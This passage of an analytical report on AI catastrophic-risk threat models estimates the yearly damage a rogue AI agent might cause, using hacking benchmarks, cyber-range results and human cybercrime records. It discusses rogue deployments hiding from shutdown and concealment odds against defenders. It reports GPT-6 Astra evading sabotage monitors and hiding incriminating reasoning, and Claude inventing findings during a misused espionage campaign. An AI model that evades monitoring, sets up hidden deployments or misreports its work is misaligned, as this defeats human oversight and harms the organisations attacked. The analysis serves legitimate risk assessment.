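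METR judged that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. At Anthropic, Rein found room for an unmonitored cloud setup big enough to run about one copy of a frontier model. He expected that if a model kept taking rogue actions, the company would catch it within days, or at most weeks. METR concluded that agents could not hide a large deployment from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a priority. It expected this to change substantially within months.

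### Finding flaws and exploiting them

To use an unknown software flaw, an attacker has to find it and then write an exploit for it. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected organisations in April 2026, was a leap forward in both. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found clear support for a leap in only one of them.

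The research group Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks test exploit writing. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead.

The recent rise in recorded vulnerabilities may reflect how hard people were looking rather than how good AI is at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to help organisations search their software. Epoch AI points to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

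Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, so Mythos Preview probably improves on them there by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. That would help a rogue agent, which has no human colleagues to sort through its mistakes. The improvement in exploit writing matters more because powerful exploits have been scarce.

### From an undefended network to a hardened one

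Writing an exploit is one step in an attack. To test whole attacks, AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must move from machine to machine towards a goal.

| Range | Target | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 attempts; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
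| Zero Energy | Company network with stronger security | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

The Last Ones has 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Models start with access to the network, so they don't have to break in. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven earlier models on the two older ranges and found that performance rose with the computing power a model could use, with no sign of levelling off. A failed attempt may therefore only mean that the model had too little computing power.

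Zero Energy is a much harder test because its designers did not plant a route for the model to find. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it in every completed run (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised AISI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

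The result is limited as evidence about real companies because a setup error gave the model a head start and no security team was watching the network. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, but that matters less here because conditional damage concerns an agent whose safeguards have already failed to stop it.

GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model earns that rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's tests on real software, in which experts supervised the model for safety but gave it no ideas. With up to 64 sub-agents, Astra broke out of a browser's protections in 29 hours. The experts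 then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of its usual defences, and Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account in less than 12 hours.

These exploits are impressive, but they aren't the elite kind that a worm like WannaCry needs. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the browser attack worked when the browser opened a malicious file. The operating system attack required an account on the machine. Still, Halstead and Righetti's respondents thought a lone professional had almost no chance of developing an elite exploit within a year, and an agent that can do this much in two days probably has a better chance.

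Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, reported more mixed results. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This is hard to reconcile with the "Critical" rating, though the set-ups differed. Irregular tested the model without access to the public internet, while OpenAI's experts let it use the web and its sub-agents.

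GPT-6 Astra succeeded in an average of 59% of attempts at Irregular's long attack scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI lists scores of 29% for Mythos Preview, 37% for Mythos 5 and zero for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the same benchmark. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were the best at hacking of any models it had released, but AISI has not yet published results for other companies' models on Zero Energy.

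### Why agents are good at some steps and bad at others

METR explains the uneven results by saying that agents do well when they can "hill-climb", meaning make many small attempts, see immediately whether each one helped, and keep improving. Exploit writing is ideal for this because the agent can run its code against a private copy of the target as many times as it needs, and each run shows whether the code works. This quick feedback also makes the skill easy to train.

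An attacker trying to stay hidden gets almost no feedback of this kind. An intruder who sets off an alarm may not find out until the defenders lock them out, when it is too late to try something else. Long-term planning has a similar problem, because the results of a bad decision can take weeks to appear and may have several causes. In one of METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as it could. 80,000 Hours reports that it made nothing in any of four runs.

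Irregular's shorter tests show the same pattern in the newest models. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but only 52% of the time at evasion. AISI has acknowledged that its earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a high score on them is weak evidence of stealth.

AI agents have probably narrowed the gap with human attackers in concealment since METR's assessment. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to sabotage a task without being noticed, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors. That would make it harder to catch by reading its reasoning. In March, this kind of monitoring was one of the main obstacles to a rogue deployment. Working in groups may also be less of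 a weakness for agents now, judging by the Hugging Face attack in July.

### What one weak skill does to a whole operation

Members of a human crew can cover for each other's weaknesses, as when a brilliant exploit writer who can't plan works for someone who can. AI agents have also had human help. In a probable Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and people did the rest. A rogue agent has nobody to cover its weaknesses, so its average skill is a poor guide to what it can achieve.

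Suppose an operation has five steps and fails if any one of them fails. Its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5$$

A human team with an 80% chance of success at each of five steps would complete all five 33% of the time. An agent that always succeeded at four of the steps but had only a 20% chance at the fifth would complete all five 20% of the time, even though its average success rate per step is higher, at 84%.

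An agent's low success rate on one step matters little if it can repeat that step without being caught. Ten independent attempts at a 20% chance give an 89% chance of at least one success. Agents can retry a failed exploit, but once they have been detected, they can't retry staying hidden.

Poor concealment therefore matters more the longer an operation lasts. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance each day of making a mistake that the defenders notice. It would almost certainly get through a five-hour attack like the fastest run on Zero Energy, but it would have a 21% chance of going unnoticed for 30 days and a 0.2% chance of going unnoticed for 122 days, the median for Mandiant's espionage groups in 2025. To have an even chance of reaching 122 days, it would need a daily risk below 0.6%. Nobody has measured the real figure for any model, and it would vary with the quality of the defence.

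Some of the human records therefore transfer better than others. Attacks that take hours or days and end in destruction, such as wiping a company's servers, depend mostly on skills that the leading agents have already shown. Long espionage campaigns depend on the skills that METR found weakest. Extortion is in between, since the break-in is quick but the crew then has to negotiate, get paid and launder the money. Conti's managers did work that was more like the money-making test that Claude Opus 4.7 failed than like Zero Energy.

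An agent that a company has put in a trusted role may need little stealth if it can do the damage in one action. A clumsy agent with permission to delete the backups is still dangerous, but a clumsy agent that tried to divert money for three years, like the bank employees in CERT's fraud cases, would probably get caught.

### Is "human-level" still the right description?

The best models are now better than "human-level" at breaking into networks. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers at finding flaws, and GPT-6 Astra is better at whole attacks. A competent professional at RAND's OC2 level would not normally produce working attacks on a hardened browser and an operating system within a few days.

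"Human-level" still overstates what AI agents have been shown to do when running a long operation alone. No public test has shown an agent staying hidden from an alert security team for months while funding itself. Ee and colleagues' OC3 threshold requires this ability as well as hacking skill, so GPT-6 Astra has not clearly met it, even though its technical skills may exceed those of many OC3 crews.

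"Human-level" may best describe models slightly behind the leading ones. A rogue agent could most easily run without a company's servers by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These trailed the leading models on hacking tasks by six to ten months in AISI's 2025 tests, and AISI has since found a smaller gap, though it cautions that they may not match Mythos Preview's jump in capability. If they do keep pace, open-weight models at the end of 2026 should be about as capable as Mythos Preview was in April, when it could take over a small, undefended company network in roughly half its attempts. That level of ability could reasonably describe a competent human attacker, at least for the technical part of the job.

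## What damage estimate do the human records give for a human-level agent?

This section estimates how much damage a rogue AI agent would do in one year if it were as good as a competent person at every step of the work and worked a person's hours, about 2,000 a year. The answer depends on which person it resembles, so the section covers three cases: an agent with an employee's access, an agent doing the work of one member of a ransomware crew, and a group of 100 agents matching a state hacking team. Real agents may work faster than people or copy themselves, but whether that multiplies the damage has to be argued separately, so the estimates assume human speed and a fixed number of agents.

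Each case has a typical value, the cost of a year without exceptional events, and an extreme value, taken from the worst comparable case on record. The arithmetic is simple enough that readers who reject an assumption can substitute their own.

### An agent with an employee's access

For an agent that can approve payments in an accounts department, the human records give an estimate of about $870,000, combining a year of theft with the employer's other costs. The insiders in CERT's study of bank fraud stole roughly $11,000 a month, or $132,000 over a year. The rest is the Ponemon Institute's average for a malicious insider incident, $742,125, which consists mostly of costs such as investigating and repairing the damage.

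That may be high for an ordinary post. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026), which analyses US cyber insurance claims from 2019 to 2025, found a median loss of $83,000, and $283,000 among companies with more than $250 million in revenue. The claims cover every kind of cyber incident and leave out uninsured losses, so the true costs were higher. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which uses publicly reported losses, gives a median of only $6,900 in 2024 for a category that combines insider misuse with accidental disclosure. Accidents make up most of that category, so the figure is weak evidence about malicious insiders, though it does show that many incidents involving staff cause small losses.

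The high end of the damage estimate depends on the agent's job. An agent with a systems administrator's permissions could do as much damage as the logic bomb cases, which cost $3 million to $10 million. One with authority to trade could match Nick Leeson, who lost Barings about $1 billion in his last two months there alone.

### An agent doing one crew member's work

Conti's income per worker was probably between $200,000 and $1 million a year, with $400,000 as a reasonable middle figure. In ordinary ransomware attacks, victims lose roughly four times what the criminals earn, so the middle figure implies $1.6 million of damage per worker a year. The low estimate is $600,000, which is three times the lowest income, and the high estimate is $5 million, which is five times the highest.

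The extreme value comes from the Change Healthcare attack, which cost UnitedHealth about $3.1 billion. If ten people carried out the attack, the size of an OC3 group on RAND's scale, each member's share is $310 million. An agent that carried out the attack alone would be responsible for all $3.1 billion.

### How many hours a state operation takes

State teams have no income per worker to start from, so the estimate has to start from labour. A model from 2023 did this for advanced persistent threats. Its purpose was to work out what kind of AI system could carry out such an attack and how long overseers would have to notice. It calculates the attack time *T* as

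$$T=\frac{W}{N\times V\times F}$$

*W* is the attack workload, the hours of skilled human labour the operation needs. *N* is the number of agents, *V* is their speed relative to a human, and *F* is the share of their effort that they divert to the attack. An agent with *F* = 0.01 spends 99% of its effort on its assigned job to avoid suspicion.

The workload estimate is based on the SolarWinds hack. Microsoft estimated that at least 1,000 engineers worked on it, but that figure is disputed, and the model uses 200. The operation ran for 14 months, from the first test code in October 2019 to its discovery, but the model includes only eight 40-hour weeks per engineer, for a total of 200 × 40 × 8 = 64,000 hours. Both reductions are guesses. If 1,000 engineers had worked full time for all 14 months, the total would be about 2.4 million hours.

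The model then uses a floor of 10,000 hours as the least work that a state-scale attack could take. The reasoning is that setting up a network of 1,000 servers around the world, like the one used by the Chinese group APT1, would probably take at least that long on its own. A second check is Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. By one estimate, ten engineers wrote it in two to three years, which is 40,000 to 60,000 hours if each worked 2,000 hours a year. A low floor suits a warning system because it gives the shortest time in which an attack could happen, but it tends to overestimate damage because it lets a group complete more operations in a year.

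The published version of the model illustrates the formula with three systems, all with a workload of 10,000 hours, but one of the results is wrong.

| Agents (*N*) | Speed (*V*) | Share diverted (*F*) | Published time | Time from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 100 hours | 10,000 hours (about 14 months) |
| 100 | 5 | 0.01 | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours (about 12 weeks) |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 hours | 0.1 hours (6 minutes) |

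Ten agents at ten times human speed do 100 hours of human work every hour. If only a hundredth of that work goes into the attack, they do one hour of attack work per hour and need the full 10,000 hours. The published figure of 100 hours would be right if the agents put all their effort into the attack (*F* = 1).

The correction makes oversight look more valuable, because the same ten agents need over a year if they have to hide and about four days if they don't. In the model, *F* = 0.1 is too high for a hidden attack, because operators would notice if their system lost a tenth of its productivity. During training, ten agents working at five times human speed with *F* = 0.001 would need 200,000 hours, or about 23 years. An agent that copies itself to servers outside the company's control doesn't have to pretend to do a job, so *F* rises to 1.

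### A hundred agents in place of a state team

The formula gives a time rather than a loss, but we can also use it to estimate how many operations a group could finish in a year. A hundred agents working human hours with *F* = 1 supply 200,000 hours of labour a year, enough for about three operations the size of SolarWinds or 20 at the 10,000-hour floor.

The only loss figure for an operation the size of SolarWinds is an estimate of $90 million in insured losses. Three such operations would cost about $280 million. As a check, Cyentia Institute puts the median loss from a system intrusion in 2024 at $1.3 million. The SolarWinds hackers broke further into about 109 organisations, so at that median the whole operation would have cost $142 million.

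Most state operations are smaller than SolarWinds, which is famous because it was so large. If each of the 20 smaller operations hits one victim and costs the median $1.3 million, the year's total is $26 million. A reasonable typical value is about $85 million, the geometric mean of $26 million and $280 million. This estimate leaves out the value of the stolen secrets.

The highest damage figure in the human records is the $10 billion that NotPetya cost, and the records don't support an estimate much higher than that. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* describes a catastrophic attack on the US power grid as a blackout of about a week for around 100 million people, and calls this four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut off 225,000 customers for up to six hours, or at most 1.35 million customer-hours, compared with about 17 billion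 person-hours in the US scenario. Because no past attack is close to that scale, a damage estimate for one would have to come from an engineering model of the grid.

### The three estimates side by side

| Case | Calculation | Typical year | Extreme year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with an employee's access | $742,000 + 12 × $11,000 | $870,000 | $1 billion |
| One agent doing a crew member's work | $400,000 × 4 | $1.6 million | $310 million |
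| 100 agents matching a state team | 20 × $1.3 million to 3 × $90 million | $85 million | $10 billion |

The state team's typical damage, divided among its 100 members, is about $850,000 per agent. All three cases therefore give around $1 million per agent per year. The estimates start from quite different data (a company's clean-up costs, a gang's income and a spy agency's hours), so their agreement is some evidence that the order of magnitude is right. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each figure could easily be wrong by a factor of five.

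| Case | Assumption | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | The agent steals as fast as a human fraudster | Little changes, because theft is only 15% of the total |
| Employee | The response costs the Ponemon average | IBM's average would raise the total to about $5 million |
| Crew | The agent earns as much as an average Conti worker | Taking over one programmer's job would save a crew $22,000 in pay, or about $90,000 of harm after multiplying by four |
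| Crew | Victims lose four times what criminals earn | Multipliers of three and five give $1.2 million and $2 million |
| State team | All the agents' effort goes into attacks | At *F* = 0.01, the group supplies 2,000 hours a year, a fifth of what the smallest operation needs |
| State team | An operation takes 10,000 to 64,000 hours | At 2.4 million hours, 100 agents would need 12 years |
| State team | SolarWinds cost $90 million | At $760 million, the estimate for the theft of US personnel records, three operations would cost about $2.4 billion |
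| All | The agent matches people at every step | Damage falls if it gets caught early, and poor concealment is the likeliest cause |

The assumptions about Conti's income and the agents' undivided effort affect the estimate most, and both raise it. A lone agent would lack the rest of Conti's organisation, and a group of agents has to be free of its operators before it can work on attacks full time.

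In March 2026, Lukosiute and colleagues updated their baseline to show how much AI would have to increase cybercrime to add $1 billion or $10 billion of damage. Adding $1 billion would take about a thousand rogue agents that each cause the typical $1 million of damage in a year, or one agent that causes as much damage as the worst year in the employee case.

### Nine models that multiply four factors

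Another way to estimate damage is to count attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of attacks by people who use AI. They range from an amateur who redirects a company's invoice payments to a top state team that steals missile designs. Each model multiplies four factors:

$$\text{yearly harm}=\text{attackers}\times\text{attempts per attacker}\times\text{chance of success}\times\text{harm per success}$$

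The chance of success is itself the product of the chances at each step of the attack.

Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for attackers with no useful AI, using data from police, government agencies and security companies. They then needed to know how the factors would change if attackers had an AI that could solve hacking problems of a given difficulty. The problems came from two benchmarks. Cybench consists of hacking competition puzzles, and BountyBench uses flaws in real software.

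No data connects benchmark scores to damage, so the researchers approached 43 experts, nine of whom agreed to take part. For each factor and level of difficulty, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their disagreements in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters and answered again separately. A simulation repeatedly drew values from one expert's ranges at a time and multiplied them, which produced a distribution of yearly harm that reflects the experts' uncertainty.

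This took so much of the experts' time that they covered only one model, a ten-person crew attacking small companies with ransomware. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered in the roles of five invented experts, and one real expert checked the answers for implausible values.

The AI systems of autumn 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine models, with the largest increase in the model of invoice fraud by an amateur. An AI that could solve every problem in both benchmarks raised expected harm further, and its abilities are probably closer to those of the leading AI systems of late 2026. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the models, and attempts per attacker was not the largest contributor in any of them.

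The size of the increases is much less certain than their direction. When Claude and the human experts both estimated the ransomware model, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences grow when the estimates are multiplied together, so the experts' increase in total harm could be more than ten times Claude's. The human answers also had flaws. One expert apparently ignored the figure for attackers without AI and gave a value a third as large, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

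Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. In an online discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one of the modellers conceded that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation. A critic there suspected that asking experts directly about the final outcome would work better than modelling the steps.

### What changes when no human is in charge

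The four factors also apply to a rogue agent, but each needs a different value. In the nine models, the number of attackers depends on how many people AI would draw into crime, while for conditional damage it is the number of agents that have gone rogue. Attempts per attacker depend partly on fear of arrest, which an agent may not share, but the agent still needs servers and working time.

The chance of success probably falls, because no criminal can take over the steps that the AI does badly. Neither benchmark tests deception, so a high score is weak evidence that an agent could carry out an attack that depends on deceiving people. The harm per successful attack may rise if the agent doesn't want a ransom.

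Murray and colleagues also use a different baseline, since they measure how much AI adds to the damage that criminals would do anyway. A rogue agent's attacks would not have happened without the agent, so an estimate for it should include all the damage from those attacks.

The four factors provide a check on the crew estimate. At an expected income of $140,000 per attack, an agent needs about three attacks a year to earn $400,000. This figure counts only attacks that a crew has claimed, so it already allows for failed attempts. With Sophos's average recovery cost of $1.7 million per attack, the damage is nearly $5 million, three times the typical value of $1.6 million. The gap arises because Sophos surveyed larger organisations, which paid about $370,000 each on average. At that rate the agent needs only about one attack a year, and the damage falls to about $1.8 million. The crew estimate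 therefore depends heavily on the size of the victims.

In two of the nine models, those for state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the expected harm. Claude attributed this to AI tools hindering skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges for attackers with AI than for those without it. Cutting the top off a lopsided range lowers its average even if the best guess stays the same. For the same reason, an average of past losses is too low if the sample happens not to include a disaster.

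### How far one extreme case moves the average

The Ponemon survey behind the employee estimate covered 354 organisations with an average of 6.3 malicious incidents each, or about 2,230 incidents costing $1.65 billion. If one of those incidents had matched the $1.3 billion loss at Barings, the average cost per incident would have risen from $742,000 to $1.32 million. Most surveys of this size will miss such a case and give an average that is too low, while the occasional survey that includes one will give an average far above what almost any victim loses.

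A few very large losses also raise the average in insurance records. Carrier Management reports on a study of 9,171 cyber claims of at least $1,000. The largest claim exceeded $500 million, which alone adds more than $54,000 to the average. The eight claims above $100 million, fewer than one in a thousand, together add at least $130,000. Similarly, Conti's attack on Ireland's health service cost more than $600 million, which adds over $850,000 to the average per victim across the 700 companies Conti is known to have attacked.

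Verizon does not publish the average of its claims, to keep the number from spreading without context, but says it is seven figures. The average is therefore at least 12 times the median of $83,000.

Cyentia Institute does publish an average. For incidents between 2015 and 2024, the median loss was $603,000, the mean was $14 million, and 5% of losses exceeded $32 million. Analysts often describe such data with a log-normal curve, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. The mean is then

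$$\text{mean}=\text{median}\times e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

Fitting the curve to Cyentia's median and 95th percentile gives *σ* ≈ 2.41 and a mean of about $11 million. This is $3 million below the recorded mean because the very largest losses are bigger than the curve predicts. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) recommends a log-normal curve for estimating a company's losses but says that the curve understates the extreme tail.

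A power law may fit the largest events better. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, started from a list of 24 cyber catastrophes over 30 years, which is too few to test any curve. They used an AI model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for smaller events with at least two victims, and found more than 150. Because insurance payouts are capped, they measured each event by its number of victims, which is a rough guide to cost. All four known catastrophes of the period were among the ten largest events, but one ranked only seventh.

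A power law was statistically plausible, with each tenfold increase in size making an event five to seven times less likely. This is close to the fivefold drop for data breaches, so here too the average keeps jumping as larger cases turn up. Henderson and colleagues extrapolate that an event with losses of $100 billion to $250 billion will happen about once every 206 years. Halstead and Righetti used a different method and estimated losses of about $100 billion for a worst-case worm. But five years of claims is little data for estimating a once-in-206-years event, and software and defences will change much sooner than that.

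A small chance of an extreme year can double a rogue agent's expected damage. The chance required is the typical year's damage divided by the extreme year's. For an agent with an employee's access, it is a 1 in 1,100 chance of causing a $1 billion loss. For the crew member it is about 1 in 200, and for the state team about 1 in 120.

Nobody knows these chances for AI agents. The human records don't provide them either, because nobody has counted the insiders and state teams that did little harm. Expert forecasts for computer worms show how much these chances matter. When Halstead and Righetti asked experts to suppose that AI able to help build worms was widely available, the median estimate of the chance of at least one $10 billion worm attack in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

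The chance of an extreme loss also varies with the agent's position. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) examined the 50 largest cyber incidents that harmed several organisations at once. Insiders or outside partners caused or contributed to 34 of them, and these accounted for 99% of the recorded losses. In Verizon's claims, incidents that spread through a software supplier had a median cost of about $253,000, three times the overall median. The top 2.5% exceeded $100 million, and the actual losses were higher still because the policies had reached their limits. The damage estimate should therefore be higher for an agent at a software supplier or a payment processor than for an equally skilled agent at a company that few others depend on. The difference may be modest in a typical year, but a disaster at such a supplier or processor could cost hundreds of times as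 much as a typical incident.

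## Do speed and tirelessness multiply the damage?

The figure of about $1 million per agent per year is based on the assumption that an agent works human hours at a human pace. A real agent can run day and night without getting tired or discouraged, and it can finish many steps faster than a person. These advantages differ in size and have different limits, though people often lump them together as "machine speed".

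The extra hours are the easiest part to calculate. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works 40 of them, so an agent that never stops works 4.2 times as many hours. Over a year the factor is closer to 4.4, because employees take holidays.

This factor applies to each worker but not to a whole crew, which can work around the clock by staggering its shifts, as Conti did. Sophos (2026) examined 661 incidents from November 2024 to October 2025 and found that 88% of ransomware launches and 79% of data thefts happened outside business hours. If attacks were spread evenly across the week, about 76% would fall outside a 40-hour work week, so the ransomware crews probably chose those hours deliberately, while the data thieves may not have.

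A lone agent gains more from the extra hours than a crew does. The agent can work all 63 hours between six on Friday evening and nine on Monday morning, more than one and a half working weeks, while the security staff are at home. An employee who stayed logged in all weekend would look suspicious, but companies expect their AI agents to run at night.

Nobody has measured how much steady attention and morale increase output, though Conti's exhausted staff and high turnover suggest that they matter. If a person does six good hours of work in an eight-hour day, an agent that never tires gains a further factor of 1.3. But agents also have lapses, such as reporting successes that never happened, which can waste more time than tiredness does.

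Faster steps could matter far more than either of these, but the gain depends on the step. An agent can search a stolen archive much faster than a person, but it must wait just as long for a victim to answer an email.

### Human intruders already outrun most defenders

If speed makes the records of human attackers misleading, it will probably be because defenders lose their chance to respond. WannaCry spread for seven hours before a researcher found the kill switch, and a faster worm would have done more damage in that time. Banks can freeze a fraudulent transfer only before the thieves move the money. If an agent finishes in minutes what used to take days, past losses may underestimate the damage it could do.

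Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, an article by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that autonomous agents would widen attackers' existing lead over defenders, who fix flaws more slowly than attackers find and use them. As an example of the limits of human stamina, it cites Russian hackers, who used up their prepared tools within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine and turned to cruder attacks. An agent that could build tools as fast as it used them up would not slow down in this way.

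The argument depends on how fast people already are, which several security companies measured in 2025. CrowdStrike (2026) timed how long criminals took to move from the first machine they entered to another. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) timed data theft in more than 750 cases, and KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) states that the headline figure describes the fastest quarter of them. For defenders, Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives how long organisations take to fix known flaws.

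| Event | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| An access broker hands a victim over to another group | 22 seconds (median) | Kutscher |
| The intruder moves to a second machine | 29 minutes (average) | CrowdStrike |
| The intruder steals data (fastest quarter of cases) | 72 minutes | Palo Alto Networks |
| The intruder reaches the server that controls logins | 3.4 hours | Sophos |
| The victim discovers the intruder | 3 days (median) | Sophos |
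| The organisation fully fixes a known flaw | 43 days (median) | Help Net Security |

An agent that reached the login server in two minutes instead of 3.4 hours would gain a little over three hours. If the victim takes three days to notice, that is about 5% more time to do harm. Attacking new flaws faster would bring a similar gain. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the attacks that CrowdStrike (2026) saw on flaws with published exploit code came within 48 hours of publication. Attacking immediately would add at most two days to a window of about six weeks, or about 5%.

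The three-day figure reflects both how slow defenders are and how long ransomware crews choose to take, because the crews announce themselves when they finish. An agent that finished sooner would do the same damage but also be discovered sooner.

Speed matters much more against the few organisations that can respond within minutes. A security team that watches its network all night has a fair chance of isolating a machine within 29 minutes, but no chance of doing so within 27 seconds, the shortest time CrowdStrike recorded in 2025 for an intruder to move to a second machine. The best-watched networks include those of banks and large technology companies, where a break-in could lead to an extreme loss. A faster agent may therefore add little to the damage in a typical year and more to the chance of a disaster.

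Recovery work after the attacks also limited past losses. Companies restored their backups, and Ukrainian engineers drove to the substations. An attacker's speed does not change how long such repairs take, unless the attacker uses the time it saves to destroy the means of recovery. Kutscher reports that human ransomware groups already target backups and the systems that manage them.

Intruders became about four times faster in a single year, which gives a rough test of whether damage rises with speed. Palo Alto Networks' figure fell from 285 minutes to 72. Over roughly the same period, ransom payments fell and the losses reported to the FBI rose by only about a quarter. The test is weak because payments also depend on how many victims refuse to pay, but neither total shows anything close to a fourfold rise.

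It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from AI. Palo Alto Networks attributes much of it to AI, whereas Sophos found no sign that AI had transformed attackers' behaviour. Access brokers now often install the buyer's tools during the original break-in, an improvement in organisation that needs no AI. This cut the time they take to hand over a victim from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds.

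### Waiting for victims, banks and updates

At some stages of an attack, the attacker has to wait for other people. A company that receives a ransom demand consults its lawyers and insurers before it replies. A bank transfer has to clear. The hackers behind SolarWinds had to wait for customers to install the tampered update. Investment fraudsters spend weeks winning the trust of their victims, who have jobs and need to sleep.

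Suppose an extortion attempt lasts 100 days, of which 60 are labour and 40 are waiting. An agent that works a hundred times faster finishes the labour in 0.6 days but still waits 40, so the whole attempt takes 40.6 days and is only about 2.5 times as fast. In general, if waiting makes up a share *w* of the original time and the labour goes *s* times faster, then

$$\text{overall speed-up}=\frac{1}{\dfrac{1-w}{s}+w}$$

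This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a faster processor helps a program that spends part of its time on something other than processing. The overall speed-up can't exceed 1/*w*, however fast the agent is.

| Share of time spent waiting | Labour 4.2 times faster | Labour 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 9.2 | 10 |
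| 1% | 4.1 | 50 | 100 |

The 40% is an illustration, since nobody has published such a breakdown for real operations. The true share must vary a lot. Wiping a company's servers involves almost no waiting once the attacker is inside, while a romance or investment scam is mostly waiting.

The law limits how quickly an agent can finish one operation, but not how many it can run. While one victim's lawyers deliberate, the agent can attack another company. Human crews do this too, which is how Conti attacked at least 700 victims, but a person can keep track of only a few negotiations at once. If an agent fills all its waiting time with other victims, the number of attacks it completes rises in proportion to its working speed. It then does the work of many human-speed agents, subject to the same limits as copying.

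A shorter operation may also be easier to hide. At the 5% daily chance of discovery assumed earlier, an intruder has a 0.6% chance of going unnoticed for 100 days and a 12% chance for 40.6 days. But this assumes that the risk depends on how long the operation lasts. If each suspicious action carries its own risk, doing the same actions in fewer days doesn't reduce the total risk, and issuing commands faster than a person could type may itself reveal the intruder.

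### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it believes works for the Chinese state was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into other organisations. The roughly 30 targets were technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. At the busiest times they made several requests per second.

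People chose the targets and stepped in at a few points to approve the move from scouting a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to go further in, and the final choice of what to take. In one example, agents worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In another, agents spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, while the person spent five to 20 minutes.

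The intruders got into only a handful of the 30 targets. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries. People had to check its claims, and Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* notes that this checking slowed the campaign.

A rogue agent would not have to wait for approval, so it could move faster than this group did. It would also have nobody else to catch its mistakes. It could easily catch some itself, such as a wrong password, because trying one takes seconds. But it would have no quick way to test whether a document is secret or valuable, so a fast agent could spend days collecting worthless files.

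### Later campaigns

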